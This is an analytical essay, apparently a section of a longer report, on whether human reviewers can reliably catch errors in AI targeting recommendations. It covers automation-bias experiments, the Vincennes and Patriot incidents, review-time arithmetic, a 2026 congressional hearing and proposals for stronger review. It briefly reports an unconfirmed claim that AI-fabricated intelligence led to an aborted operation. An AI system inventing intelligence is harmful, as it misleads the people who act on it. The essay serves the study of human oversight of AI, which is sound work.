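President Trump told *Time* magazine in April 2026 that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. The Israeli military gave a similar assurance about Lavender, saying that analysts must verify each target. Neither assurance covers how often those people notice mistakes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to software that only recommends targets, so it sets no standard for reviewing those recommendations.

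### How much review can remove

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 10% of them are wrong. If reviewers reject 80% of the wrong ones, 20 get through, or 2% of all recommendations. If they reject only 20% of them, 80 get through, or 8%.

The result also depends on how reviewers treat the 900 correct recommendations. A reviewer who rejected every fifth target without looking at it would stop about 20% of the wrong ones, but the remaining list would be no more reliable.

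| Reviewers reject | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of wrong targets, 5% of correct ones | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| 20% of wrong targets, 5% of correct ones | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
| 20% of all targets, at random | 80 | 720 | 10% |

To do better than chance, reviewers need evidence that distinguishes right recommendations from wrong ones, and enough time to examine it. A reviewer who has only the image of the armed men at the well lacks that evidence, however careful he is.

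When real targets are rare, even good reviewers let many errors through. In the earlier example of vehicles on a road, 495 of the 590 flagged vehicles were civilian. Reviewers who rejected 80% of the civilian vehicles and approved every hostile one would still approve attacks on 99 civilian vehicles and 95 hostile ones.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Reviewers can make the opposite mistake to automation bias and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

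Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own.

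People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure includes people who corrected a mistake, so it does not measure automation bias alone. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most.

The participants had little reason to trust their own answers, since on average they identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing. They could therefore defer to a machine without ignoring better evidence, but a trained reviewer should have more than a guess to rely on.

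Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the visible features, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested, but this description made almost no difference to the comparison group.

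These rates may understate how easily both groups were misled, because they seem to include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no right answer to abandon. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If they were as accurate in the test, cadets abandoned about 11% of their right answers when the AI's advice was wrong, and the public about 35%. The reported rate of algorithm aversion, about 45% in both groups, is harder to interpret because it seems to count everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, including people who were already right.

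The cadets volunteered for a short exercise in return for a little course credit, and they knew more about AI than the public did. The test measured only mistakes that people make by following advice, not how often they miss a problem because the software gave no warning. Such a miss apparently happened before the Minab strike, when staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

### Simulated strikes

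*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported much greater deference in a task where people could not check the answer. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

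| | In person (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before hearing from the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed with them, participants in the online group were less accurate than chance. They could check its answer only against their memory, much like a reviewer who receives the label "hostile" without the footage. But the participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real military procedures.

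The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a close replica of a real targeting system. The experiments instead found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), researchers describing what appears to be the same work add that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that more detailed information removed this difference. The researchers found no automation bias, but they urge caution because this is a single study.

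This is better evidence about soldiers than the other experiments provide, and it counts against the assumption that they approve whatever a machine suggests. But approving fewer strikes doesn't show that they can pick out the wrong ones, since a reviewer who distrusts the software may reject good and bad targets alike, as in the last row of the first table. Similarly, detail that makes people more willing to approve a strike helps only if the target is right.

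Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Holbrook's participants were unsure and had nothing to check their judgments against, while the cadets could look at the wings and tail again. None of these experiments measured how reviewers perform at the end of a long shift with a commander waiting for the list.

### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacker and shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and transmitting a military one.

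Aegis had the right data on the aircraft, but the crew had to interpret them. This is more accurate than the account by Kahn and colleagues, who write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, and Navy investigators suggested finding a way to mark aircraft on them as ascending or descending. The case is therefore evidence for better displays as well as against trusting people under stress.

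Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in units whose established practice favoured the automated settings. According to the British inquiry, the crew that fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and its training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

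*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* lists these incidents among the most tragic results of automation bias. But the term only loosely fits the crew that fired on the Tornado, because they had no identity signal from the jet and very little information beyond the machine's label. A better-trained crew might have been more suspicious of the label, but it would still have needed another source of information, such as a working link to someone who knew where friendly aircraft were.

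Full automation would have prevented the 1988 disaster only if the software had been designed to act on the aircraft's climb and civilian transponder code. In 2003, a fully automated system would still have fired at the Tornado. Both crews also thought they were under attack, so they could not wait, whereas people reviewing a list of buildings usually can.

### Eighty-six seconds per target

American forces had about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. One team reviewing all of them in 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each. Each additional team working at the same time would have added another 86 seconds per target.

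| Teams working at once | Time per target if all 1,000 need review that day | Time per target if 900 have already been through review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 12 hours |

The last column matters because armed forces prepare many targets months or years before a war. The figure of 86 seconds is therefore not an estimate of how long anyone spent on a target in Iran, and the Pentagon has not published the number of review teams. But target information goes out of date, as it did at Minab, so old targets still need a check against recent evidence. If each check took one team half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of team time. Finishing in a day would require 21 teams working at any given time, or 63 teams in eight-hour shifts.

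Such numbers conflict with one of the software's main attractions, that it needs fewer people. A team of 20, as in the Maven exercises, would have about seven people on duty at a time if it worked in three shifts. If each person reviewed targets alone and did nothing else, they would have about ten minutes per target at the pace of that first day. A large headquarters has lawyers and other staff who can share the work if someone assigns them to it.

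Targets that appear during the fighting leave less time to prepare. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a fighter pilot who must choose quickly from a list supplied by a drone's AI and overlooks a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat. More time would help that pilot, but it does not always prevent mistakes, since analysts in Kabul watched the white Corolla for eight hours and still misread it.

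Slow review can also fail if commanders accept a low level of confidence in targets. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds for each decision, and think its use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders allowed. If so, giving operators an hour for each decision would not have fixed the problem unless the army had also asked them to apply a stricter standard.

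### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They spoke at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that investigates human rights but cannot pass legislation. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

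Human Rights Watch, one of those organisations, had already set out its reasoning in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). It shares the concern that decision-support software can weaken the judgement it is supposed to assist, and warns that the standard of civilian protection "drifts downward" as states get used to this. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) raises the same concern about proportionality.

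The figures on pace support the witnesses' concern, but the experiments support it only in part. The Israeli results suggest that some military reviewers are too sceptical of software rather than too trusting. Even if reviewers have no bias towards machines, an approval step may be inadequate for other reasons, such as too little time or evidence.

Three Democratic senators asked for investigations the same month. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, their letter cited a report that US Special Operations Command Pacific had distributed intelligence containing false information, possibly invented by AI, and that the military had aborted an interdiction operation as a result. The senators released no independent confirmation of the report. If the report is true, the first review missed the error and someone caught it later, which supports having more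 than one check.

### People and machines checking each other

Defenders of the software can reply that people also misidentify targets without it, so the useful comparison is between people with and without its help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which AI advice reduced errors when it was correct and increased them when it was wrong. Participants classified images of dark and light cells, some of them close to evenly mixed. On mixed images where the AI gave wrong advice, they made errors 35% of the time, compared with 4% for people working alone. Warning them that the AI could be wrong reduced their error rate only to 32%. On similarly mixed images where the AI gave correct advice, they made errors 3% of the time, compared with 13% for people working alone.

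In that task, wrong advice raised the error rate by 31 percentage points and correct advice lowered it by 10. Across a mix of images, the AI would therefore reduce errors only if its advice was wrong on fewer than about one in four. The same calculation for targeting would need real error rates and would have to weight killing a civilian more heavily than missing a truck.

More accurate software may also make reviewers less careful. A review of earlier research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose an army replaces software that is wrong 10% of the time with software that is wrong 2% of the time, but its reviewers become less careful and catch 20% of the errors instead of 80%. Uncaught errors would fall only from 2% to 1.6% of all recommendations.

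Software can also check people, as Maven could have done when it spotted the shepherd before the analyst did. The safest version lets the software object to a target but not add one. If people trust it too much, they will miss some real targets, but they won't attack civilians because the software recommended it. Holbrook's participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, which suggests that people might resist warnings about civilians less than recommendations to attack. This arrangement would protect only against errors the software can detect, and an army that wants more targets has little reason to limit its software like this.

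Better displays are a less demanding change. Citing Romeo and Conti's 2025 review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Kahn and colleagues say the most effective designs make people engage critically with an answer and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For the pickup on the dirt road, a link to the moment when the men loaded the long object would help a reviewer more than a sentence explaining that it "resembles a machine gun", which gives the reviewer nothing to verify.

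Another suggestion is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that people were much worse at matching faces when the AI was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces the problem. Deciding first is probably not enough by itself, because the participants in Holbrook's experiments did so and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. They might have kept their answers more often if they could have looked at the symbol again.

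A second independent reviewer could remove most of the remaining errors. Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong and each reviewer rejects 80% of wrong targets. After one review, 2% of the original recommendations are wrong and still approved. After two, the figure is 0.4% if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. As with a second classifier, the gain depends on that independence, so the second reviewer should use different evidence and not know that a colleague has approved the target. A second review roughly doubles the work, so an army short of reviewers would have to accept fewer strikes per day.

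### What a reviewer must be able to see, do and refuse

Devitt (2022) argues that people are morally to blame for a harm only if they knew the situation they were deciding in, could intervene, and were free to make the decision. She worries that armies will put good soldiers in positions where they meet none of these conditions and then hold them responsible. A reviewer must also meet these conditions to judge a decision rather than just sign off on it.

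Reviewers must be able to see the evidence for a recommendation, with its date and source, and any evidence against it. For the pickup, that means the original footage and the places it stopped, including clinics and markets. Reviewers also need at least one relevant source that the software did not use. Otherwise, they can check whether the software's conclusion follows from its data, but not whether the data are complete or current.

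Reviewers must be able to act on a doubt, for example by requesting another viewpoint, telephoning someone, asking for a smaller weapon or postponing the strike until the road is clear. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", a reviewer who needs ten more minutes must either guess or lose the target. The time allowed should depend on how long the missing check takes, and an average such as 86 seconds per target does not measure that.

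A reviewer's refusal has to stop the attack, at least until someone with new evidence reopens the case. Reviewers should not lose pay, promotion or standing for refusing, and they should not have to meet a quota of approvals. Silence must not count as consent, because if a weapon fires unless somebody objects in time, an absent or overloaded reviewer has the same effect as one who agrees. A gun defending a ship from missiles may have to work that way, but strikes on a list of buildings can wait for approval.

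An army can test whether its review meets this standard. Airports project images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. A targeting headquarters could similarly plant wrong recommendations among real ones, with a safeguard that prevents anyone from attacking them. If reviewers caught 40 of 50, their true catch rate would probably lie between 66% and 90%. The planted cases would need to include believable errors, such as a school still labeled as a military site, because reviewers would reject obvious errors at a glance.

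*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Lawmakers could usefully ask for the share of the system's errors that reviewers catch, the share of correct targets they reject, and the time they spend on each decision. No armed force has published all three figures for a system it uses in war.
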